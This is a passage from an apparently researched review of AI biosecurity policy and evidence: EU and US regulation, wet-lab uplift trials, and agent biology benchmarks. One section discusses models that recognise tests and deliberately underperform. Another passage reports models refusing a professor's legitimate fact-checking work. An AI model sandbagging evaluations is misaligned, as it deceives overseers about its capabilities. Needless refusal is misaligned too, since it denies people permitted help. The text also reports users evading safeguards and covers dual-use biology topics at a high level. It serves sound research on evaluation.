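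These requirements put the EU between the first and second degrees of obligation. A regulator can object that a test is out of date, but the developer still chooses the test and the threshold, so regulators struggle to compare results, as GovAI finds.

The EU differs most from the states in enforcement. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) lists the enforcement powers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, impose fines, and have a model taken off the market.

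The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before their release.

The AI Office began using its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its evaluation unit has only 36 people, who have to cover cyberattacks and loss of control as well as biology, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging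 Face break-in from a company blog post, and urged the office to be more active.

### Proposals for stricter laws

No U.S. federal law imposes comparable duties. In mid-2026, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Members of Congress have since proposed three quite different replacements for this system.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of a bill in June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require large developers to publish frameworks much like those the states require. It uses the states' figures for revenue, deaths and property damage. The publication requirement is still the lightest degree of obligation, but fines could reach $1 million a day.

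For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but states could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office says the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general able to enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill would turn the current minimum into a maximum. Developers' biosafety duties might change little at first, but a state that wanted to require better tests might have to wait three years. Nobody had formally introduced the bill by early December.

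John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been negotiating a more ambitious bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cruz has said they are working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Stan (2026), relaying Reuters reporting in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

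In mid-September the negotiators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about who would run the safety tests, which is an especially important question for biology. A company that stood to lose a lot of money would probably go to court, and the government would have to defend its decision with the same indirect evidence that has left developers unable to say whether their own models had crossed a threshold. The bill would be much easier to enforce if it also defined an adequate test.

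**The Cantwell framework.** Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is not part of those talks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she released six principles in October. Under them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for frontier models, the government and third parties would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. This is the clearest federal proposal for testing models against a set standard. Cantwell has not yet written it as a bill, so the penalties and the effect on state law are not settled.

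A committee aide suggested dividing the testing by subject. Government experts in national security might test whether a model can design a biological weapon, while private evaluators might test whether agents deceive their operators. This would use classified knowledge and reduce the number of people handling the most sensitive biology. But it might leave out organisations such as SecureBio, which have more recent experience of testing these models than most government bodies.

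On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1. Newsweek reports that the bill would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to large developers instead of letting them choose their own, and the Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency.

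Another bill, SB 27, would let the same office limit the computing power that developers use for frontier research. Newsweek notes that the Obernolte–Trahan draft could conflict with some of California's proposals if Congress adopted it as written.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Degree of obligation | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow one's own framework | Overrides local rules on the same subject |
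| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; applies from 2027 | Publish and follow one's own framework | Adds to other laws |
| Illinois's law | Enacted; applies in stages from 2027 | Publish and follow one's own framework, with an annual audit | Reserves the subject to the state, not its cities |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Between following one's own framework and testing to a set standard; the regulator can restrict a model | Does not apply |
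| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Not introduced | Publish and follow one's own framework | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation when last reported, in the autumn | A duty of care, with a government power to block releases | Overrides state AI laws |
| Cantwell framework | Principles only | Testing to a set standard | Undecided |
| California's AB 1 | Introduced | Assessment before use or release, with state-assigned evaluators and a power to suspend models | A federal law could override it |

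Even the Senate draft does not require permission for every release. Its power to block models and AB 1's power to suspend them come closest to such a requirement.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of misuse it had found and disrupted between December and August, which gave supporters of regulation some evidence of what people try to do with these models. The account included five cases in which people had used Anthropic's models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers in two of the cases wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more potent. Scientists also do such work to understand how pandemics might start.

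Bettelheim and Owens link the disclosure to growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards instead of relying on voluntary consultations. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that the most powerful models "are being reviewed for high-end national security risks". The argument is that if people are already trying to use AI for dangerous biology, the public shouldn't have to depend on each company's willingness to look for them and report what it finds.

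The cases are good evidence that the demand exists. They also show that a developer's access controls can fail, since Anthropic says that state actors of concern "routinely evade" its own. But they don't show that anyone was building a weapon or that Claude gave anyone much uplift. Anthropic acknowledges that the same research can be beneficial or harmful and that sophisticated users can hide their intentions. It also says that the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

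Five cases from one company are also weak evidence of how common such attempts are. Anthropic could count only the attempts it noticed, and a developer that looked less carefully would have had fewer to report. The two cases involving dangerous viruses concerned researchers, but the developers' shared threshold concerns people with little expertise, so these cases are of little help in judging whether that threshold is set at the right level.

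Stricter testing before release might not have prevented any of this. A biology test can show that a model can help with dangerous research, but not which customers will ask for that help. Anthropic's remedy is to verify users through information about their accounts and institutions, and to keep enough data to spot misuse. None of the three state laws requires developers to check their customers.

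Those laws probably would not have required Anthropic to report the five cases either, because no one is known to have come to harm. Anthropic chose to disclose them. The cases are therefore a stronger argument for a duty to report serious attempts at misuse than for any particular biology test.

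## Whether test scores predict what people can do in a laboratory

Company frameworks and the new state laws both rely on developers' test results, most of which come from written questions. Models score far higher than specialists on such questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored about 61% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 21.6%. But companies set their biology thresholds by what a person could do with a model's help, which would require laboratory work. In the largest experiment on whether models help with such work, people with AI were no more likely than people without it to finish a demanding series of laboratory tasks. Researchers disagree about how reassuring that result is and whether it would hold for newer models.

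### What the written tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund it, according to the Forum's June 2025 notice, *Latest from the FMF*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts took this and similar tests. Each question listed four to ten statements, and the expert had to pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could use any resource except AI or their colleagues.

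Virologists can ask a colleague or repeat an experiment in their own laboratories, so a score of 21.6% doesn't mean that they fail four times out of five there. But models answer in the same format, so comparing the two scores is reasonable. Tricks of wording don't seem to explain the models' lead, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's revised version of the test, which is harder to answer by shortcuts.

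The research organisation Epoch AI defends benchmarks as the only kind of evaluation that people can easily compare across companies and over time. Benchmarks lose that value as models approach the maximum score. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), statistically estimated how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. It found that many tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". Researchers still need evidence from people doing laboratory work to support that link to real-world risks.

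*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a review by Turner (2026), also focuses mainly on the gap between scores and risk. Refusals are one reason for the gap. When Turner asked a group of AI agents to check his manuscript's facts, nearly every model he tried refused some of the work because of its subject. Scores that leave out refusals therefore don't show how little help even a professor with a legitimate purpose may get.

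### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who doubt that high scores predict laboratory performance usually point to tacit knowledge. A model can describe how to keep a sample free of contamination, but it can't steady a person's hand or see what they have overlooked.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues, 2026) argues that this objection lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure in the right order, or to recognise a common failure, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to different conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has written about, can take years. The paper accepts that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argues that biosecurity professionals should not rely on lack of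 experience as a general protection, because the simplest route to causing harm requires only the more basic skills.

As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. Those figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, so the figures are weaker evidence about someone working alone with a chatbot.

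A novice without a teacher should fail at nearly everything if basic skills are a serious barrier. If Jia and colleagues are right, the novice should instead manage routine work within weeks but get stuck at steps that require judgement, where a good adviser might help.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of this so far. Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates. Half studied biological sciences, and about a third studied other sciences or engineering.

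An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

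The researchers set five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

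The researchers had announced in advance that the main outcome would be how many people completed all three tasks at the core of the process. With AI, 4 of the 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four (P = 0.759).

The single tasks gave a more mixed picture. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarises the success rates.

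| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was larger and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This comparison is less reliable because people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out in ways that random assignment can't balance. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average.

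The cell culture result is good evidence for Jia and colleagues' view. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard without a mentor, since it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it. Most people in both groups failed the other two core tasks.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell these models, helped to fund the trial along with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. The researchers consulted the funders on some of the design but gave them no authority over it. They registered the main outcome before the participants started and settled their analysis before they knew who had used AI, so they had little room to choose a convenient result.

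### Why nine successes leave the answer open

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two more successes could change the apparent result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8%, and the models would have seemed slightly helpful instead of slightly harmful. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

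The researchers had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a companion survey of 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that the respondents forecast 12% without AI and 27% with it. The researchers and the respondents both overestimated how well novices would do and how much AI would help them.

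Because so few people in the internet-only group succeeded (6.6%), the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to roughly 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge effect but poor evidence against a moderate one, which could still matter if enough people tried.

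Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), which would raise a success rate of 12% without AI to about 17%. The model gave an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

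They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22, but the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early advantage is counted again at later steps. The results are best read as evidence that models helped people get started and get further, though the trial couldn't establish whether they helped people finish.

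Mid-2025 models most likely provide a modest benefit. In METR (2026), a co-author of the trial writes that several experts lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results. That was sensible, but concluding that models don't help at all would have been a mistake.

### Why the models' knowledge did not carry over

Models were already good at the written tests at the time of the trial. The AI group could use OpenAI's o3, which, according to METR, had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models still helped the novices so little.

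Experts wrote the benchmark questions, using precise technical terms and including the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts are relevant, what to ask next or whether the model's answer is wrong. A model that answers experts' questions well may answer a novice's question badly because the question is worse.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. If lack of use were the main problem, heavier users would probably have done better, though struggling participants may have asked the most, which could hide a benefit.

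Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which supports the view that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. During the trial, the AI group became somewhat less confident in the models, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

The models sometimes gave wrong advice. They often gave good step-by-step guidance on cell culture but did much worse on the DNA assembly task, where they had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials. This was also the only task on which the AI group had the lower success rate.

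### What went wrong in the DNA task

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a closer look at that task, based on chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. To succeed, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them, which requires only a computer. They then had to join the pieces in the laboratory.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the other 44 had known what to do but failed in the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect materials and then used the incorrect ones, so they redid the count based on what each person used in their last attempt.

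| Stage reached by the AI group | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 17 |

By this count, 31 people got a choice wrong that they could have made correctly at a computer, and 17 failed after choosing correctly. Among those who chose correctly, 41% succeeded (12 of 29). The original coding implied 21% (12 of 56). The difference matters because a better language model can correct a bad choice of materials, but it may do much less for someone who understands the plan and can't carry it out.

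Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes that 2025 models made and cope better with badly written prompts. The researchers expect later trials to find more uplift. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group.

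The rate from that calculation is almost certainly too high, because the 29 were not a random sample. They had already got through a difficult stage, so they were probably more careful or more able than the other 31, which might also have helped them at the bench. If none of the 31 could have done the practical work, the success rate among all 60 would have been only 20%, even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the 31 would have done, and say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%".

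Counting last attempts may also distort the results, because someone who failed several times with the right pieces might have concluded that the pieces were wrong and switched to others. That failure would then be counted as a bad choice of pieces, even though it began as a practical failure. The numbers are also so small that, even if the 29 had been a random sample, 12 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

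Most importantly, the 41% describes people within one group, not a difference between the two. Random assignment made the groups of 77 and 76 people comparable, but selecting people by what they did afterwards removes that comparability. The reanalysis is good evidence that bad advice, and not only poor manual skill, held people back, but it is weak evidence about how many would have succeeded with good advice.

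### Novices working at a computer

Zhang and colleagues ran a study with novices and models of about the same generation, but without a laboratory. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between AI and only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, took on longer computing tasks using either AI or only the internet, with up to 13 hours allowed for some tasks.

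Access to AI made the novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests the experts had taken. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

A critique called *Novice Uplift?* points out that novices' accuracy was only about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even those with AI usually got the answer wrong. Only ten people answered the written questions, though each answered many.

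A more basic difficulty is that the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so novices would often have done better by copying the model's answer every time. The study therefore underestimates what people could get from these models on written questions, but some of the improvement could come from novices passing on answers they don't understand. In a laboratory, people have to turn an answer into a series of actions and notice when one of them has gone wrong.

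The two studies used very similar models, so newer models can't explain why this one found a fourfold gain and the Active Site trial found an uncertain 1.4-fold one. The participants and the scoring also differed, but the most plausible explanation is that models helped much more with answering questions than with producing living cells in a laboratory.

Anthropic's trials of its own models also tested planning. Zhang and colleagues write that novices in these trials planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without Claude. The company found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. A better plan gives an attacker a real advantage, but the gap between a plan and a finished weapon is wider than the gap between anything the Active Site participants made and a real pathogen. Earlier uplift studies were also extremely small,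 with perhaps 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues.

In RAND's 2024 exercise, 12 teams spent 80 hours each on their attack plans, according to the online research report *Bioweapons*. The exercise found no significant difference, but it is now too old to support claims about what current models add.

### A small study at Los Alamos

Only a few researchers have put novices in a real laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Their task, which took three days, was to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein.

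On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives three of five for the group without AI, but describes only two successes, one on each attempt.

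Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, including people in the internet-only group, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the work a pilot and acknowledge that it was too small for a statistically significant result. Their observations are more useful. An early version of the study used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The text-only model they used later seemed to avoid this, but some people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

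Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of uplift should give up on statistical significance and concentrate on describing how AI helps or fails to help. They argue that people vary too much and that trials will nearly always be too small. Detailed observation is useful, as the SecureBio and RAND work on transcripts and notebooks shows. But without a comparison that can detect a difference, people on each side of the debate can interpret the same observations to suit their own view. After the Active Site trial, some people took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects us, and others replied that the models had not been good enough.

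### Models that recognise a test

The comparisons so far assume that a model tries equally hard in every setting. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do worse, for example to avoid restrictions that a high score would bring. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-6 Astra system card that such awareness limits what the company can learn from its tests of the model's behaviour.

If a model underperforms on the Virology Capabilities Test, its score will understate what it knows, and a company could wrongly conclude that the model is still below a threshold. Underperformance can't explain a high score, so it doesn't support the argument that models are less capable than they appear. SecureBio's four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra had different safeguards but all scored between about 59% and 62% on the test, so the safeguards did little to lower scores on the questions the models answered. The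 variants could still have underperformed deliberately in the same way, because they all came from the same underlying model.

A trial with human participants is probably harder for a model to recognise as a test than a multiple-choice question with ten numbered statements, because a confused student asking why their cells have died looks like an ordinary user. A model could still infer that it was being tested if dozens of people asked about the same five tasks, and if it then held back, the trial would underestimate uplift. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Active Site trial. Researchers could check by having experts read a sample of transcripts for errors that the same model does not make when asked the question in another context.

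### What trial would settle the dispute

In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that technology companies were rushing to reduce the threat of AI-assisted bioterrorism. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) relays the newspaper's point that risks are harder to assess in biology than in cybersecurity. The wet-lab study the newspaper covered is probably the Active Site trial rather than a new one. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it and Sentinel Bio were funding a large study in which novices would attempt a laboratory procedure with AI or with the internet alone. Active Site's trial began less than two weeks later with the same design and funders.

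A new trial seems to be on its way. According to *Active Site*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, a mentor expects to have data from "a new 2026 novice uplift study", including chat logs and notebook entries. Active Site had not published any results from the study by early December 2026.

A repeat of the 2025 trial with newer models would need to be larger or designed differently. If 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded again, the researchers would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would need fewer if they gave participants more time or chose tasks that about half of them could complete. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. This would have helped in the Active Site trial, where only people who had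 succeeded at cell culture could go on to produce the virus.

The choice of groups matters as much as their size, because researchers need results for models with different scores to find out whether those scores predict laboratory success. One group could use a model from 2025, another a higher-scoring model from 2026, and a third only the internet. If higher scores predict laboratory success, people using the newer model should do clearly better than people using the older one. Developers would have to keep the older model available for this comparison.

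A further group could test the tacit knowledge argument directly by attempting the same harmless tasks with correct written instructions from experts and no AI. If most people still failed, better text from a language model would be unlikely to help them much. If most succeeded, the barrier would be a lack of good advice, which models are getting better at giving. Both sides should write down in advance what result would change their minds. METR gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a finding that would now be easier to interpret, because the 2025 trial established how novices do without AI.

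METR thinks too few people can run a trial like Active Site's, the first of which took a team of four more than a year. Money is a smaller obstacle, since that trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench benchmark. METR proposes a trial about every six months, covering several models at once, with benchmarks used in between. Companies could then use each trial to check what their benchmark scores mean, without delaying every release by eight weeks.

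By METR's count, companies launched four new frontier models during the 2025 trial alone, so any result will describe models that are no longer the newest. METR accepts that its plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result. The company can't do that once it has let people download the model.

Even a decisive trial with novices would provide little evidence about whether models reach developers' upper thresholds, which concern experts working on new threats. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects these to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before. The trials would also need closer oversight, because a team that succeeded might produce something dangerous.

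## Whether current tests cover AI agents that use biological tools

The laboratory trials tested people who asked a chatbot for advice. An AI agent can also do part of the work itself by running biological tools. These are specialised programs, often AI models, that analyse or design molecules and genetic sequences. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. Drug and vaccine researchers rely on such tools, but most of the tools take expertise to run, which has limited who could misuse them.

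In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent and a tool together may have abilities that neither shows when tested alone. A language model may be poor at designing proteins, while a design program can't find the right data or check whether a result makes sense. An agent that operates the program well could do all of these. The first tests of such combinations suggest that agents can operate some biological tools, though not reliably. They provide much less evidence about whether the resulting designs would work.

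### What the Forum asks of developers

The Forum describes two kinds of risk. The first is that agents could lower the barriers to entry by choosing a tool for someone, preparing its inputs, fixing errors and explaining the output. This requires no scientific advance, only giving more people access to what experts can already do. The second is that agents might recreate tools that their makers have kept private. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that this is realistic, because the version without safeguards sometimes beat the published tools it was rebuilding.

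Agents could also increase the worst harm that a skilled group could cause. An agent might find patterns in biological data that people would miss, improve designs with less trial and error, or combine several tools in a project too complex to manage by hand. The two risks correspond roughly to the lower and upper thresholds in developers' frameworks.

The Forum also names three kinds of actor. Non-experts might use agents to do work that would otherwise take years of training. Experts, including those working for states, might use them to work faster and avoid detection. The third kind is the agents themselves, which the Forum lists under loss of control. It is concerned that harmful activity would be harder to notice or stop if agents worked with little supervision. It does not describe an agent starting a weapons project on its own.

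The Forum suggests that developers consider evaluating whether agents can use tools on their own, complete multi-step work, and reproduce private tools from public information. It also suggests testing whether agents can rebuild tools or datasets from which their makers deliberately removed dangerous material. It specifies no tasks, scoring method or threshold, so a company could follow the advice with almost any test of an agent. The Forum lists "robust evaluation methodologies" as future work.

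### ABC-Bench

SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the best-documented tests of agents in biology. It sets out seven principles for such benchmarks. A benchmark should test abilities that could contribute to serious harm, without publishing dangerous information. It should give models the tools that agents normally have, cover a range of abilities, and include tasks that correspond to steps on a path to harm. Scoring should be objective, testing should be fast enough to keep up with new models, and the designers should say exactly which people they compared the models with.

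ABC-Bench has three tasks, all of which the agent does at a computer. In one, it designs short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. In another, it writes a program for a laboratory robot that joins such pieces. The third concerns the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. All three tasks fall within the "automated processes" domain of the Forum's classification.

Software scores the finished product, so no person or language model has to judge it. For the robot task, the software checks whether the program runs and moves the right volumes of liquid. Agents can get partial credit. Each of the eight models attempted every task ten times.

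| Task | Average score of experts | Scores of models that answered | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | Three models refused at least half the time |
| DNA-order screening | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | Three models refused every time, and one over 90% of the time |
| Programming a robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | Rare |

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, but for the screening task this can be true only of the models that answered.

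The experts had PhDs in biology or similar experience, and at least two years of programming in Python. Nine to thirteen of them completed each task, with up to five hours to do it. Their scores were low partly because they had to write code, whereas biologists normally design DNA with a dedicated program. Several made coding errors. The comparison is therefore good evidence that agents are better than most biologists at coding this kind of task, but weaker evidence that they understand the biology better.

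The researchers also checked the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a robot, and a person loaded them and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. This task was much easier than the DNA task in the Active Site trial because the model worked from a commercial kit, with instructions and DNA supplied. But the result suggests that automation could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack.

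ABC-Bench covers only part of the Forum's concern. Its agents get web search and general software for handling biological data, but no specialised AI tools for designing or evaluating molecules.

### Agents with specialised tools

SecureBio's other agentic benchmark, *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), does include such tools. It divides a protein design project into a planning task and eight practical steps, some of which involve running design software or interpreting AlphaFold 3's predictions. At each step, the agent receives any correct answers it needs from earlier ones, so a mistake in one step doesn't affect later steps.

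Seven of the 15 models refused everything. Of the others, only Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score on every practical step at least once in ten attempts. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of completing the whole project by multiplying the success rates for the steps, which gives just under 3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The estimate treats the steps as independent. It also counts only perfect scores as successes, so a real project might succeed more often if partly correct work is enough.

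Eleven human experts attempted three of the tasks. They did about as well as the best models at running the design software, but worse at planning the project and picking the most promising designs. An expert working with a model might do better than either alone, but the study did not test this.

RAND's assessment, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026), examined more basic abilities. The researchers first asked seven agents to choose suitable tools. Many scored about 80% on plain questions, such as which program would best generate a protein structure. On questions about a specific biological project, many scored between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain some of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets had different questions, so the drop doesn't prove that the project context itself lowered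 the scores.

The agents then had to use two tools that RAND had already installed, one to reproduce published calculations and the other to redesign a protein. They usually approached the work sensibly but often failed because of a single mistake, such as mishandling a data file. Grok 4.3 repeatedly abandoned the protein task after wrongly concluding that its computer wasn't powerful enough. Lee and colleagues think that even a person who didn't know the tool might have prevented many of the failures by watching the agent and asking questions.

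Giving the agents more biological information did not reliably help, and on one version of the protein task many agents did worse with it. A biologist may therefore struggle to predict what information an agent needs.

These results support the Forum's worry about lower barriers. They provide almost no evidence about a higher ceiling of harm, because RAND did not check whether any of the redesigned proteins would work. RAND also had no human comparison group. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well as closed ones on the simpler protein, but the tasks were too basic to reveal any gap at the highest levels of capability.

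*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what tools add. It had 15 models propose designs before and after using biological tools, and scored the designs mainly against existing laboratory measurements, so none had to be made in a laboratory. The average risk score rose from 0.359 to 0.475, on a scale where zero is the average of the variants already measured and one unit is a standard deviation. The share of designs in the riskiest tenth rose only slightly, from 21.4% to 23.5%.

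Even this modest gain may not come from the tools. The models also had up to four rounds to revise their designs, and revision alone often improves an answer. Wang and colleagues ran a comparison with the same number of rounds and no tools, but the results were too noisy to separate the two effects.

### How the Global Risk Index rates tools

Evaluators also have to choose which biological tools to include. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025 to identify the most worrying tools. They found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries. According to Chan and colleagues, almost as many appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

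*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how researchers sorted the tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and narrowed them down to 57 at the frontier. They rated each for abilities relevant to misuse and for maturity and availability, then combined the ratings. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 tools were "Red", meaning that the researchers recommended action, and 15 were "Amber", meaning that they wanted a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

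More than 60% of the Red tools are open source, partly because availability counts towards the rating. Because these tools are open source, their makers can't withdraw them.

The Index is a sensible way to choose tools for testing, and RAND took both tools in its agent study from the high-priority group. But it rates tools individually. Zakaria warns that a tool's technical complexity does not make it safe, because connecting it to a general-purpose AI system could make it easier to misuse. So a rating could become outdated when agents improve, even if the tool hasn't changed. RAND plans to replace the static list with a continuously updated observatory, along with a calculator that tool makers can use to assess their own products.

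### Who should be responsible
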